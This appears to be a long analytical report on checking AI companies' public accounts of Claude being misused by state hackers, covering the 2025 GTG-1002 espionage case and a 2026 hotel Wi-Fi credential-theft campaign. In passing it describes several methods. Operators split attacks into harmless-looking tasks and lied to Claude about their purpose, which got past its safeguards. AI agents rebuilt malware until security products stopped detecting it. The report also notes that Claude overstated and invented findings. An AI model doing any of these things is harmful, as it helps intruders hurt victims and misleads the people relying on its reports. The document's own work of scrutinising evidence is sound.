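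Some of these organisations have probably had to tell their customers or a regulator, but they are hard to identify in public breach notices because there are so many candidates. Ransomware.live's *Shinyhunters*, a page on a site that tracks extortion gangs, lists 161 victims in 17 countries and gives an average delay of 92 days, apparently between an attack and its listing. Anthropic's account gives the duration of some breaches in hours but not their dates, so a searcher has to consider the whole period from December 2025 to August 2026 and some months after it.

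A public incident can resemble one in an AI company's report without good evidence that they are the same. *ShinyHunters Attack Impacts Over 12.4 Million CarGurus User Accounts* (2026), by ThaiCERT, Thailand's national CERT, reports that the gang stole data from the online car marketplace in February 2026 and published it after the company refused to pay. The month and the gang's name fit Anthropic's description, and a website could loosely be called a "technology provider". But ThaiCERT mentions email addresses, phone numbers and car-finance applications, whereas Anthropic described identity numbers and payment cards, and no reliable source links the two incidents.

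Similar methods are no better as evidence. Japan's national CERT has tied a rise in data leaks partly to attackers abusing the interfaces behind mobile apps, according to The Hacker News' *Japan Sees Sharp Rise in Web Data Leaks Amid Mobile API Abuse* (2026). frkoo looked for keys in mobile apps, but so do many others. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* describes a study by the news site Cybernews, which started with 1.8 million Android apps, picked out 38,630 that advertised AI features, and found at least one secret in the code of 72 per cent of those. This was security research, yet its source, method and initial number of apps all match the description of frkoo's operation.

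Matching two accounts of a breach by description is guesswork if they share only the type of company, the gang's name and a round number of records. The match becomes evidence when both accounts include a detail that hardly any other breach has, and neither took it from the other. For example, an incident-response firm might report that an intruder at a software company copied about 2,100 sets of Microsoft sign-in tokens, belonging to more than 40 organisations, in a day and a half. If the firm had counted the tokens before Anthropic published the same figures, the match would be good. If the firm wrote its report afterwards, a reader would want to know whether its figures came from the logs or from Anthropic.

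The best evidence would be a statement from a victim that Anthropic had warned it and that it had then found the listed addresses in its own logs on the right dates. Anthropic says it contacted victims in this case, so some may be able to confirm this, but no named organisation appears to have done so publicly. Neither CyberScoop's account nor *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) names any victims.

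### Reasons for publishing little

Protecting victims' confidentiality is probably the best reason for withholding evidence. A victim may be negotiating with extortionists or may not yet have told its customers, and other criminals could try to break in the same way once they know its name. But most useful evidence can be published without naming the victim, and if the victim has already announced the breach, the AI company can ask for permission to confirm the connection. It can also describe behaviour instead of publishing raw traces, as Anthropic did in its study of banned accounts.

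Privacy and communications law is a more complicated reason for companies to withhold evidence. An attacker's conversation with a model may contain stolen medical or bank records, and in the European Union even an IP address can be personal data. US law restricts when some communications companies may disclose the contents of customers' messages, although it is less clear how these restrictions apply to conversations with an AI model. These are good reasons not to publish transcripts, but much weaker reasons to withhold the hash of a malicious file or the date an attacker used a rented server.

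Anthropic's practice suggests that it has some discretion over which details to publish. In the GTG-10007 case, it disclosed that one suspect had been an intern at the security company Sangfor and was applying for a job at another, QiAnXin. In the same report's biology cases, it withheld the institutions, the countries and the biological agents, as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes. Those users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

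A live police investigation can justify silence for a while. If police are watching a server, publishing its address could prompt the attacker to wipe it. In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, the founder of a security company, thought that working with police or victims, building defences, or containing the threat could each explain the two months between detection and disclosure in the November 2025 case. All of these come to an end, so they justify only a delay. In the meantime the company can share indicators privately, as Anthropic (2025) did with the authorities after that summer's extortion case. This helps defenders, but the public can't check what the authorities received or what they concluded from it.

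Publishing indicators can also warn the attacker. Someone whose account has been closed already knows that the AI company found it, but not which servers, domains and stolen passwords the company has connected to the account. They could use a full list to decide what to replace, and a description of the detection method to avoid being caught next time. A group that watches security products as closely as GTG-20006 would presumably read published indicators too. This is a strong reason to keep detection methods secret, but not to withhold details of a server that the attacker abandoned months ago.

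By the time a report comes out, a listed address may belong to somebody else, and new searches for it will then produce mostly false hits. Companies should therefore publish the dates when they saw each address in use. In a case about fraudulent dating apps, Anthropic gave the address of a proxy together with its network, its purpose and the month in which it saw the traffic, April 2026. A month is a wide window, but other investigators can use it to decide which logs to search. Evidence that nobody kept is harder to make up for. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. Under that system, somebody would have to preserve the evidence as soon as an alert appeared.

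Critics suspect self-interested motives. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them unquestioningly. A single post is not evidence of a motive, but an AI company has an interest in how these reports look. A dramatic account of what a model did for hackers advertises the model, and exact dates would reveal how long the company took to notice the misuse.

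On the other side, Martin points out that Anthropic published in-depth analysis and indicators, while OpenAI's comparable report did not include them. He also quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting such threats and now works at Google. Agranovich expected some coverage to blame Claude without mentioning that Anthropic had uncovered the misuse itself, and he warned that companies will stop sharing unless somebody rewards or requires it. Google also publishes such reports, so he is not neutral. But he and the critics agree that bad publicity gives companies a reason to publish less.

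Outsiders can't determine a company's motives, but they can ask whether any of the other reasons explains why a particular piece of evidence is missing. For example, Martin notes that Anthropic's report gives no broader figures on how much misuse the company detects. Publishing the number of accounts it banned for hacking in those nine months would not identify a victim, reveal a suspect's messages or show an attacker which server to abandon.

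## The 2025 Claude espionage report: which claims outsiders could test

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published a 13-page report on an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The report names no victims and contains no indicators of compromise, so outsiders have had to judge the case mainly from what Anthropic's staff wrote and what they later told journalists and Congress.

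### The campaign as Anthropic described it

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It counted roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Its investigators confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

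The operators had written a framework, a program that connected Claude Code to common hacking tools and divided each attack into small tasks. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The campaign had six phases:

1. A person entered a target, and the framework set Claude to work on it.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, often while doing the same for several other targets.
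3. Claude looked for a weakness, worked out how to use it and reported back. A person decided whether to go ahead.
4. Claude collected credentials inside the network and tested where they worked. People reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
5. Claude searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. A person approved what the group would finally take.
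6. Claude kept notes on the whole operation, so that another operator could take over or resume it later.

Claude often overstated what it had found, for example by presenting publicly available information as a critical discovery, and sometimes made things up. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Two Anthropic employees later added details. Jacob Klein, who leads the threat intelligence team, gave an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Claude for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath on 17 December 2025. His testimony is in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's published record of the hearing.

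### The break-ins and the tools

The break-ins should be the easiest part of the report to confirm, because every victim has its own logs. But Anthropic did not publish the exact number of intrusions, their dates or the countries where they happened. Nor did it explain how its investigators validated them. They may have asked the victims to check their logs, or only judged that the output in Claude's conversations looked genuine. The difference is important because Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

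The victims, any incident-response firms they hired and the authorities that Anthropic contacted could settle the question. An organisation that Anthropic did not notify would struggle to recognise itself in the report. One of the most specific descriptions, of a technology company where Claude searched databases for proprietary information, could fit many companies.

Some later accounts describe the campaign as more successful, or more focused on American targets, than Anthropic did. CyberScoop wrote that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had counted 30 targets and only a handful of breaches. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, wrote of about 30 "US targets". Graham's written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security describes the targets as systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies".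 Some of those companies may well be American, but if most of the victims were abroad, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have had less to confirm.

Anthropic also listed only the types of tools the group used, such as network scanners and password crackers, and noted that nearly all were open source. Graham added that the group had reached Claude through a private network that hid where its connections came from. That network's addresses would probably be the most useful evidence for an outsider, because the tools look much the same whoever uses them.

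Anthropic has shared such details privately. According to Graham, the recipients included other AI companies, which could search their own account records for the same addresses. A match that one of them reported publicly would be good independent evidence of the group's infrastructure, and might also show whether the group had used other models.

### The attribution to China

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. But its report did not disclose how the company had identified the hackers, as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, points out.

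Klein and Graham later gave some reasons for the attribution. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that the targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham also mentioned lunch breaks. Klein said he could not reveal all the evidence.

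The infrastructure is potentially the best of this evidence, because other companies and governments track the servers that Chinese groups use and could compare their records with Anthropic's. The public cannot make that comparison. The choice of targets is weaker evidence, since large technology companies and government agencies interest most spies.

Working hours suggest people with office jobs in a particular time zone. They don't distinguish a government employee from a private contractor, and a careful group could fake them. The holiday would narrow down the possible countries, but neither man named it. China's National Day holiday starts on 1 October, about a week after Anthropic's ten-day investigation should have ended. The accounts may have been active for longer than the investigation, or the two men may have meant another holiday. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the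 date.

China rejected the accusation the day after the report came out. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics. He called such accusations groundless, said China opposes hacking, and objected to "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". He could have made this general denial whether or not the accusation was true, but he was right that Anthropic's report contained no public evidence for the attribution.

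Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd for a Chinese spying operation. She told CyberScoop that such a group could have used a private model, where no American company would be watching, and concluded that the hackers wanted attention, perhaps to show Washington what they could do. Graham's testimony is hard to reconcile with this, because he described a group that went to great lengths to hide. He thought the group probably chose Claude because the model was good at coding and at working as an agent.

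### The use of Claude

The report's best-supported claim is that the hackers used Claude, and even the critics mostly argued about how much the model had done. Anthropic can know that the hackers used Claude directly from the conversations, but it has published none of them.

Investigators who recovered the attackers' machines could check Anthropic's account without its help. Claude kept structured files listing the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. Investigators could compare any of these files they found with a victim's logs.

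Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only Claude usage, but also made the broader claim that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". That may be true, but showing it would require other companies' records.

### What the 80 to 90 per cent could measure

Anthropic has described Claude's 80 to 90 per cent share of the work in several ways. In the report, it is a share of "tactical operations" or of "all tactical work", but the humans' 10 to 20 per cent is a share of "total effort". In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham said Claude had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tasks. At the hearing, he applied the figure to the work that had previously required humans.

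Total effort differs from tactical work in that it ought to include, for example, building the framework, which tactical work presumably doesn't. Klein called the framework the hardest part of the whole system and said that people had built it.

The report includes two worked examples, one of breaking into a system and one of copying a database. Each lists the steps that Claude and the human operator took and how long they needed. The table shows Claude's share of the work, calculated from those lists in three ways. Anthropic did not say that it used any of these methods, and the examples may be simplified.

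| Measure | Breaking in | Copying a database |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 14 of 16 (88%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Time | 86–99% | 86–99% |
| Approvals to go ahead | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

Claude did most of the work, measured by either steps or time, but a person decided whether to break in and which data to take.

Anthropic based its figure on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests at a rate of several per second. Nobody can type that fast, so this is good evidence that software was sending the requests. It is much weaker evidence of who decided what to send. If an operator tells an agent to test 500 stolen passwords and the agent makes 500 requests, the software has sent 500 of the 501 messages, but the human made the only important decision.

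A high peak request rate is also weak evidence of how active the rest of a campaign was. At five requests a second, 5,000 requests take less than 17 minutes. Anthropic called the rates "sustained" but did not publish how long they lasted.

Some of the decisions may have come from fixed rules in the attack framework rather than from a person or Claude. Anthropic wrote that Claude broke attacks down into tasks for other copies of itself, but also that the framework's logic kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. If a programmer had written a rule that a certain scan always follows a certain result, Claude did not choose to run that scan. A figure that divides the work only between AI and humans does not count steps set by such rules separately.

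Anthropic also observed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, and saw this as confirmation that the model was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to read. This is plausible, but an operator who gave Claude long files one at a time and asked for a one-line summary of each would produce the same pattern.

The human share is even harder to measure, because much of it happened where Anthropic could not see it. If an operator spent an afternoon trying a password that Claude had invented, or a month writing the framework in another program, that time would not appear in Claude's records. Claude's failures would appear there, and each useless attempt counts as a request. Both effects would make the AI's share look larger than it was. Work that the operators gave to another company's model would make it look smaller.

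Anthropic could improve the estimate by counting how often a person chose the next step in the prompts. An outsider would need a sample of those prompts and Anthropic's definition of a unit of work to check the result. The attackers' own computers would be better evidence, since they might contain the framework's code and some record of what the operators did by hand.

Others have also dropped the figure's qualifications when repeating it. Two US senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote that Claude had executed 80 to 90 per cent "of the operation without any human involvement". At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction". Congressional staff had been more careful, writing "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*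 (2025). That is closer to Klein's own description. He told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic, and that after Claude found a target's systems, a person reviewed the results before Claude began testing them.

### Whether Claude made the difference

Klein and Graham both estimated that Claude did the work of about ten people. Graham called the figure preliminary, and neither explained how Anthropic arrived at it. It is also unclear what the ten people would have been doing. A fair comparison would be with the same operators using ordinary automation, such as network scanners.

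Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But in a LinkedIn post that CyberScoop quoted, she wrote that the public still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in or how reliable the model's output was. Prompts, code samples and examples of failures would have helped defenders learn from the case.

Graham testified that most of the attempted break-ins failed and that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Claude may still have been useful to the attackers. If a small team can attack 30 organisations at once, a few successes may be a good result, and nobody outside the group knows how many it would have managed without Claude.

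Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less well-funded groups might now be able to carry out large attacks of this kind. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic described the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. A weaker group would need to get the framework from somebody else or have a model build it. The French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029, who worked alone, is a much better example.

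There is independent evidence that AI agents can do this sort of work. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter who also testified at the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, cited Stanford research in which an AI agent outperformed nine of the ten human participants in a test on a live network. Of the vulnerabilities the agent reported, 82 per cent were valid. This makes Anthropic's account more believable, but it can't show how much Claude helped this group.

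### The dispute over missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no indicators and described only off-the-shelf techniques, which security products could already detect. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he concluded in the post, which CyberScoop quoted. A consultant who goes by Kostas T made much the same complaint and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

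Beaumont also thought that existing defences would probably catch the group's open-source tools, and suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being called out for this. A BleepingComputer article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes his Mastodon post. It also quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who dismissed the report as "marketing guff" but called AI "a super boost".

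Anthropic had already conceded one of Beaumont's points. It wrote that the operation relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and it did not claim that the attackers used new malware. The main disagreement is over whether automating familiar techniques is important. Coates told the subcommittees that the methods might not be new, but that using AI to coordinate a complete operation was a critical development. In The Star, James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took a position between Beaumont's and Coates's, saying that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI but that people still directed key elements of it.

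Klein, speaking for Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and other organisations with information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to share them with the general public. Protecting victims or an investigation may have justified some of this secrecy, but Klein didn't give either as a reason. His answer weakens Beaumont's suspicion, because a company that feared scrutiny would be unlikely to send its evidence to other experts. But the public doesn't know how many indicators Anthropic shared or whether any recipient found a match.

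A public list might have confirmed some of the break-ins, but it would have done very little to settle the argument about autonomy.

### What Congress asked and what it learned

Congress took up the case within two weeks. In a letter of 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, but Anthropic sent Graham instead. The letter describes the campaign in detail, but its footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article about the case.

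Graham's testimony included some details that the report had left out. He said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, after one of its automated systems raised an alarm and people investigated. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham replied that the attackers had hidden their connections, split the work into harmless-looking pieces and deceived the model about what the work was for.

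Graham could say less about the government's part. Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA can see when hackers misuse AI tools, and Graham was not familiar with the details. Brecheen asked which part of the department he should thank for working with Anthropic. Graham did not name one and offered to follow up. He runs a research team, so his colleagues may have known the answers. Testifying under oath gave him a strong reason to be accurate, but he was describing his own employer's evidence.

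Graham's exchanges with the committee, the two congressional letters, and the articles in CyberScoop and The Star contain no independent confirmation of the break-ins. None of them quotes a victim, an incident-response firm such as Mandiant or CrowdStrike, the FBI, CISA or an allied government as having seen the intrusions firsthand. The case also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, but an entry that relies on Anthropic's report adds no new evidence.

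This silence does not show that Anthropic was wrong. Victims and agencies often keep quiet, and Anthropic says it notified both, so some may have confirmed parts of its account privately.

On 2 December, Hassan and Ernst wrote to Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, and requested answers by 9 January 2026. They asked when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies had joined the investigation, and whether any evidence showed that the group had attacked US agencies or contractors. If Cairncross could answer the last question from those agencies' own logs, he would have evidence of the intrusions that did not come from Anthropic.

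## The 2026 hotel Wi-Fi espionage campaign: the companies' accounts compared

In the summer of 2026, hackers took over guest Wi-Fi networks at hotels in several countries and used them to steal travellers' Microsoft accounts. Three companies described the campaign from different kinds of evidence, so outsiders can check much more of it than they can of the 2025 Claude espionage case.

Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues (2026) at ReliaQuest, a security company that looks for intrusions in its customers' networks, published the first account, *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, on 23 July. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) followed on 31 July. Microsoft makes Windows and runs the accounts that the hackers wanted, so it can collect evidence from both. Anthropic, which could see GTG-20006's use of Claude, published its case study of GTG-20006 on 10 September.

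### How the attack worked

Many hotels make guests go through a captive portal, a sign-in page for the Wi-Fi, before they can use the internet. The gateway behind that page also handles guests' DNS requests, which look up the numerical address of a server from a name such as microsoft.com. Anyone who controls the gateway can return a false address, even if the guest has chosen another DNS service. In an example from Capraro and colleagues, a guest's computer asked Google's public DNS server for a Microsoft address, and the gateway intercepted the request and answered with the address of an attacker's machine.

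Some guests then saw a fake Microsoft sign-in page, while others saw malware disguised as a browser or Windows update. In a third version, the attackers abused device codes, which Microsoft provides for signing in on devices that can't show a normal sign-in page. The attackers requested a code for their own session and persuaded the guest to type it into Microsoft's real website. When the guest signed in and passed any second security check, Microsoft gave the attackers access to the account.

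The timeline uses Microsoft's dates except where it names another company.

- **27 February 2026:** The oldest server address on Microsoft's list appears. Microsoft dates the group's phishing to the same month.
- **28 April:** A second server appears.
- **Early May:** The group starts redirecting traffic from hotel networks.
- **June:** ReliaQuest's researchers date the activity to this month at the latest.
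- **1 to 10 July:** A new malware server and two malware files appear.
- **16 July:** Some of the attackers' pages start sending guests to the device-code trick.
- **23 July:** ReliaQuest publishes its report.
- **31 July:** Microsoft publishes its own.
- **10 September:** Anthropic publishes the GTG-20006 case.

| Claim | Capraro and colleagues, ReliaQuest | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
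| Method | False DNS answers from hotel gateways, fake Microsoft pages, device codes in a few cases | Redirected DNS and web traffic, fake Microsoft pages, device codes, malware | DNS records changed through Wi-Fi vendors, malware; device codes in the wider operation |
| Start date | June 2026 or earlier | February for phishing, early May for hotel Wi-Fi | No date for the hotel attacks; the whole report covers December 2025 to August 2026 |
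| Victims | Travelling staff from many industries; gateways in the US, India and Saudi Arabia | Hotels and similar venues in several countries | At least three Wi-Fi vendors; guests connected with Ukraine |
| Malware | None named | CornFlake, ChocoShell and a control panel, FruitStone | PowerChrome, WUEngine, Shadow C2, MiniPlasma, CloudSyncSvc, GiftDrop (Android), DarkSword (iOS) |
| Actor | No attribution; methods similar to APT28's | Storm-2945, part of Midnight Blizzard | GTG-20006, "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard |
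| Attackers' use of AI | Not mentioned | Supported "a significant portion" of operations | Used at every stage; agents rebuilt malware after detection |

### Matching servers and domains

ReliaQuest and Microsoft were clearly describing the same infrastructure. In ReliaQuest's account, Capraro and colleagues list four domains and three server addresses, and all seven are among the twelve indicators that Microsoft published eight days later.

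ReliaQuest and Microsoft also agree on what two of the domains were for. The ReliaQuest researchers saw the device-code trick on ms365-live[.]com. On a related domain, ms365-device[.]com, they found only a control panel for uploading and rotating web pages, and judged with medium confidence that the attackers meant to use it for the same trick. Microsoft lists both domains as device-code redirects.

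The dates of these indicators suggest that Microsoft had evidence of its own, although it had read the ReliaQuest report and could have copied them. Six of the seven shared indicators have a first-seen date before 23 July, the day ReliaQuest published its report. The earliest, 28 April, is more than a month before the activity ReliaQuest reported. Microsoft first saw the seventh, the domain ms365-device[.]com, on 23 July. ReliaQuest's researchers examined it the same day, and Microsoft may have learned of it from them.

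Microsoft does not explain what "first seen" means, and it could have looked up some of the dates afterwards. But it evidently had much more than ReliaQuest's list, because it published three server addresses and two file hashes that are not in the ReliaQuest report and analysed the malware in detail.

### CloudSyncSvc and the Cloud Sync Service

Microsoft's account and Anthropic's are linked mostly by similar descriptions. Microsoft found that CornFlake, a program that gives the attackers remote control of a Windows computer, installs itself as a background service with the display name "Cloud Sync Service". The attackers' control panel is titled "CloudSync Console". Anthropic lists CloudSyncSvc among the group's Windows malware, and "Svc" is a common abbreviation for "service".

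These are probably the same program or parts of one toolkit. However, the attackers chose the name because it sounds like ordinary software, and another group could have picked it for the same reason. The match also isn't exact, since the service's internal name is svchost32. None of the other names match, but that is only weak evidence against a link, because security companies often name malware themselves.

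The malware's behaviour is a better basis for comparison. Both companies describe a password stealer that arrives as a fake update, alongside a second program for remote control. Both also found that the malware stops the computer from receiving new virus definitions, which is more distinctive than stealing passwords. According to both, the attackers registered their own devices with the victim's organisation after getting into an account.

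Microsoft had published all of this almost six weeks before Anthropic did, and Anthropic mentions the CaptiveCrunch report, so a reader can't tell which of these details Anthropic would have reported without it. Anthropic's additions are more useful. Microsoft had seen instructions for installing an Android app and suspected that the group might be targeting phones. Anthropic named the Android malware, GiftDrop, and also described an attack on iPhones. If an investigator found signs of either on the phone of somebody who had used one of the affected networks, the finding would support details in Anthropic's account that Microsoft had not published.

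A file hash or server address that appears in both Microsoft's list and Anthropic's indicators for this case would be far better evidence than two similar names, provided Anthropic found it in its own records.

### How the attackers got into the Wi-Fi

Microsoft had not established how the attackers first got in. It noticed that many affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, and suspected the attackers had reached services shared by several venues. Anthropic then reported that GTG-20006 had used stolen administrator credentials to break into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. That would explain the pattern Microsoft saw, since one company's credentials could give access to the networks of many hotels.

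Capraro and colleagues instead thought the attackers had found gateways with management pages open to the internet and got in through weak or reused passwords. They had only low to medium confidence in this because they could see little of the devices. The attackers may have used both routes.

The accounts also differ on what the attackers changed. Anthropic describes altered DNS records, each of which normally affects one name. The ReliaQuest researchers saw gateways return the attackers' addresses for every DNS request. Anthropic may have used "DNS records" loosely, or the two companies may have seen different hotels. The Wi-Fi vendors could settle both questions from their logs, which should show who signed in as an administrator and what they changed. None of the three companies names these vendors, and outsiders can't yet test Anthropic's statement about them.

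### Different views of the victims

Capraro and colleagues saw redirected traffic from companies in finance, law, health care, energy and retail, and concluded that the attackers were targeting travelling employees in general. According to Anthropic, the group was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, such as government officials and drone manufacturers.

Both accounts can be right, because a hijacked gateway intercepts every guest's traffic and the attackers can decide afterwards which guests matter. Anthropic reports that the attackers' servers received each guest's traffic, device identifier and IP address, and that the group combined data from the devices with guest information stolen from hotel management systems to choose people for further attacks. ReliaQuest could see whose traffic the attackers redirected, but not which guests they were interested in.

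A group that first wants to find out who is staying at the hotel has a reason to collect everyone's traffic. This offers another explanation for why the attacker redirected every request instead of picking out useful ones, which puzzled the ReliaQuest researchers. They thought it might point to a less sophisticated or less careful attacker than APT28.

Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted in planning, reconnaissance or live attacks. That figure covers the whole operation, including the theft of mailboxes from drone component makers and a break-in at a North African government agency. CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which suggests more successful break-ins than Anthropic claimed.

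### Two Russian suspects

In July, the press linked the hotel attacks to APT28, a group that works for Russian military intelligence and that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. Microsoft then linked the attacks to a different group, Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear. The US and UK governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

There were good reasons to suspect APT28. Fortune's *Hackers With Ties to Russia Target Hotels Across Europe* (2017) reported that the security company FireEye thought APT28 was probably behind attacks on hotel guests in eight countries that July. Google Cloud's *APT28 Targets Hospitality Sector, Presents Threat to Travelers* reported that the group had looked for the computers that controlled hotels' Wi-Fi. In April 2026, Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle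 attacks* described how Forest Blizzard had redirected DNS requests through hacked home and small-office routers to intercept Outlook traffic.

Capraro and colleagues compared the hotel attacks with that kind of router campaign, which they call FrostArmada. They found the methods similar but did not attribute the hotel attacks to APT28, because they found no shared servers, shared code or revealing mistakes by the attackers. They also noted that the domains and addresses did not match those from earlier APT28 campaigns, and that reports on FrostArmada had not mentioned device codes.

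The title of ReliaQuest's podcast page, *Compromised Hotel Gateways, Fake Microsoft Domains, and the APT28-Adjacent Campaign*, used looser wording about APT28, and the headline of Lagonsin (2026), *APT28-linked campaign hijacks hotel Wi-Fi for logins*, went a little further. CyberInsider's *Hackers use DNS poisoning on hotel Wi-Fi to steal Microsoft 365 accounts* (2026) was more careful and explained that the researchers had stopped short of naming APT28 as the attacker. A reader who saw only the headlines would think that ReliaQuest and Microsoft disagreed more than they did.

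Microsoft acknowledged the similarities to Forest Blizzard but attributed the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. It relied mostly on evidence from stages of the operation other than the traffic redirection. Storm-2945's phishing resembled that of Storm-2372, another part of Midnight Blizzard that used device codes throughout 2025. Both groups also copied email through the same Microsoft interface, approached people through messaging apps and chose similar victims. ReliaQuest had mainly compared how the attackers redirected traffic, while Microsoft could also compare what they did inside people's accounts.

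Microsoft is well placed to make that comparison because it runs the accounts. But outsiders can't repeat it, since none of the twelve published indicators is tied to Storm-2372. Device-code phishing isn't distinctive enough by itself to identify the group, and Microsoft notes that other attackers use it too. The DNS method doesn't identify APT28 either, because Microsoft had described it publicly about a month before the hotel attacks began, so a different group could have copied it.

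Anthropic adds a little evidence for attribution, reporting that one operator spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz", and that the group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. This fits a Russian state group but is weaker evidence of which one. Embassies and foreign policy experts are typical Midnight Blizzard targets, but drone control systems would presumably interest Russian military intelligence at least as much as Midnight Blizzard.

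Anthropic's phrase "consistent with public reporting" may refer largely to Microsoft's report. Martin wrote that Anthropic had cited Microsoft's investigation linking the activity to Storm-2945. Anthropic's case study mentions the investigation only when describing the method of theft and malware delivery, and does not use the name Storm-2945. The overlaps make it reasonable to conclude that GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 are the same group, but Anthropic did not state this.

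Government statements provide little direct evidence about this campaign. ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), a warning issued on 27 July, repeats findings that security researchers had already disclosed. It gives the same starting month and countries as the ReliaQuest report and should not count as a second source. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the US government had previously linked Midnight Blizzard to the SVR. That link concerns who Midnight Blizzard works for and doesn't establish whether it attacked the hotels. The Russian Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

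### What the evidence shows about AI

Capraro and colleagues do not mention the attackers using AI. This does not contradict the other two accounts, because a false DNS answer looks the same whether a person or a model set it up.

Microsoft wrote that AI supported a significant portion of the operations but did not say how it measured this. Its most specific evidence comes from ChocoShell, a script that steals passwords and sign-in tokens. The script's detailed comments explain the purpose of each decision, including how to avoid particular Microsoft detection signatures. Microsoft thought the consistent, well-explained code might have been written by an AI model, though comments are as weak a clue here as they were in the Amazon cloud attack. Investigators can't apply the same test to CornFlake, because turning source code into a finished program removes the comments.

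Anthropic describes a much larger role for AI. The group's system for keeping its malware hidden worked in four steps:

1. AI agents checked whether security products had detected any of the group's malware.
2. If they had, the agents changed the malware and rebuilt it.
3. The agents were meant to repeat this until the security products no longer recognised it.
4. The new version went onto disposable servers, from which victims would download it.

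Other agents chose and registered domains, set up phishing servers and sent the emails. The human operator mainly edited these agents' instructions. The AI also ran commands, collected passwords and moved between machines inside victims' networks, but Anthropic says the operator directed these steps. The case is therefore stronger evidence of automated preparation than of AI agents deciding for themselves how to move through a victim's network.

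Microsoft's observations are consistent with the rebuilding system. Microsoft saw the group change CornFlake rapidly, and comments in ChocoShell show that a person or a model was working around specific detections. But the attackers' control panel has an ordinary form for building new copies of CornFlake, with options to scramble the names and text inside the program. An operator could use it to produce many different files without AI, so a rapid series of new hashes alone would not confirm Anthropic's account.

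Timing would be a better test. Microsoft knows when it released each detection and could compare that with when the next version of the malware appeared. If new versions regularly appeared within minutes, day and night, and changed only the part that Defender (Microsoft's security software) had recognised, somebody had almost certainly automated the work. Microsoft's data would still not show that Claude made the changes, that agents started each rebuild without being asked, or that the human mostly edited instructions. To check those claims, an investigator would need Anthropic's account records or the attackers' own machines.

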